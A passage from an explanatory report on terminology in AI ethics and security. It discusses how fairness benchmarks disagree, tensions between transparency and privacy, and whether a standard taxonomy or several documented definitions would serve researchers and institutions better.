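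Tests of language models show something similar. On the income test in *DecodingTrust*, more knowledgeable models tend to look less fair. On BBQ, models that reason well should look less biased, since they notice when a passage doesn't contain the answer. A researcher who used only one of these tests might conclude either that fairness and capability conflict or that they go together, depending on the test.

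Transparency can also support privacy or conflict with it. McCormack and Bendechache describe a theoretical proposal in which more transparency improves privacy, because "transparency" there means disclosing what data a system uses. Li and colleagues warn that protecting private data can make it harder to explain a decision in detail. A bank could follow the proposal by telling customers that it reads their spending records. But it would face the conflict Li and colleagues describe if explaining a refused application meant describing other customers with similar records.

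Some conflicts are real under any sensible definition. With differential privacy, a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes published figures less accurate. But a claim that "fairness and accuracy conflict" is incomplete without the metrics and the population it applies to.

### One vocabulary or several

The simplest remedy would be for everyone to use the same words in the same way. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts in AI, cybersecurity and policy what the field of AI security should do first. "Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" came ninth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. Cost-effectiveness took account of importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing, so the experts seem to have considered a taxonomy a fairly easy improvement rather than an urgent one.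 The ranking covers only AI security and reflects the opinions of a small group.

Gekker and colleagues note that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or addressing the effects of advanced AI on national security. They argue that without common language, researchers, funders and policymakers may miss chances to collaborate. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how often it happens or how much harm it does.

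A single vocabulary would make searches more complete and counts easier to compare. It would also require fewer crosswalk tables. Linking ten frameworks directly to one another takes 45 tables (10 × 9 ÷ 2), while linking each to a shared vocabulary takes only ten. However, every comparison between two frameworks would then go through two tables, and each can lose some detail.

The case for keeping several vocabularies is partly practical. Thousands of existing papers would keep their old terms, so reviewers would still have to search for all of them. Courts won't change what "discrimination" means in law because engineers have agreed on a metric. Some differences also reflect real disagreements. People who think fairness means equal approval rates and people who think it means equal treatment of those who would repay understand each other well enough, and a shared definition would only favor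 one side. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn against "premature standardization" and want substantive disagreements documented. Their proposed glossary would include several definitions of a term where several are in use.

The benchmark findings are a reason to state definitions rather than rely on shared terms. The bias benchmarks already share the word "bias" but rank models differently, and agreeing on a broader definition wouldn't change that. If a score were labelled "accuracy on ambiguous questions about social groups", a bank buying a model would at least know what had been measured. Shared terms work better for narrow quantities with a formula, such as equal opportunity or ε, because two people can check that they mean the same thing.

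Definitions and mappings help only if people read and understand them. Gekker and colleagues suggest testing how well different audiences understand them. A bank, for example, could give its engineers, lawyers and loan officers the same definition of "fair" and the same ten decisions, then count how often they agree on whether a decision meets the definition.
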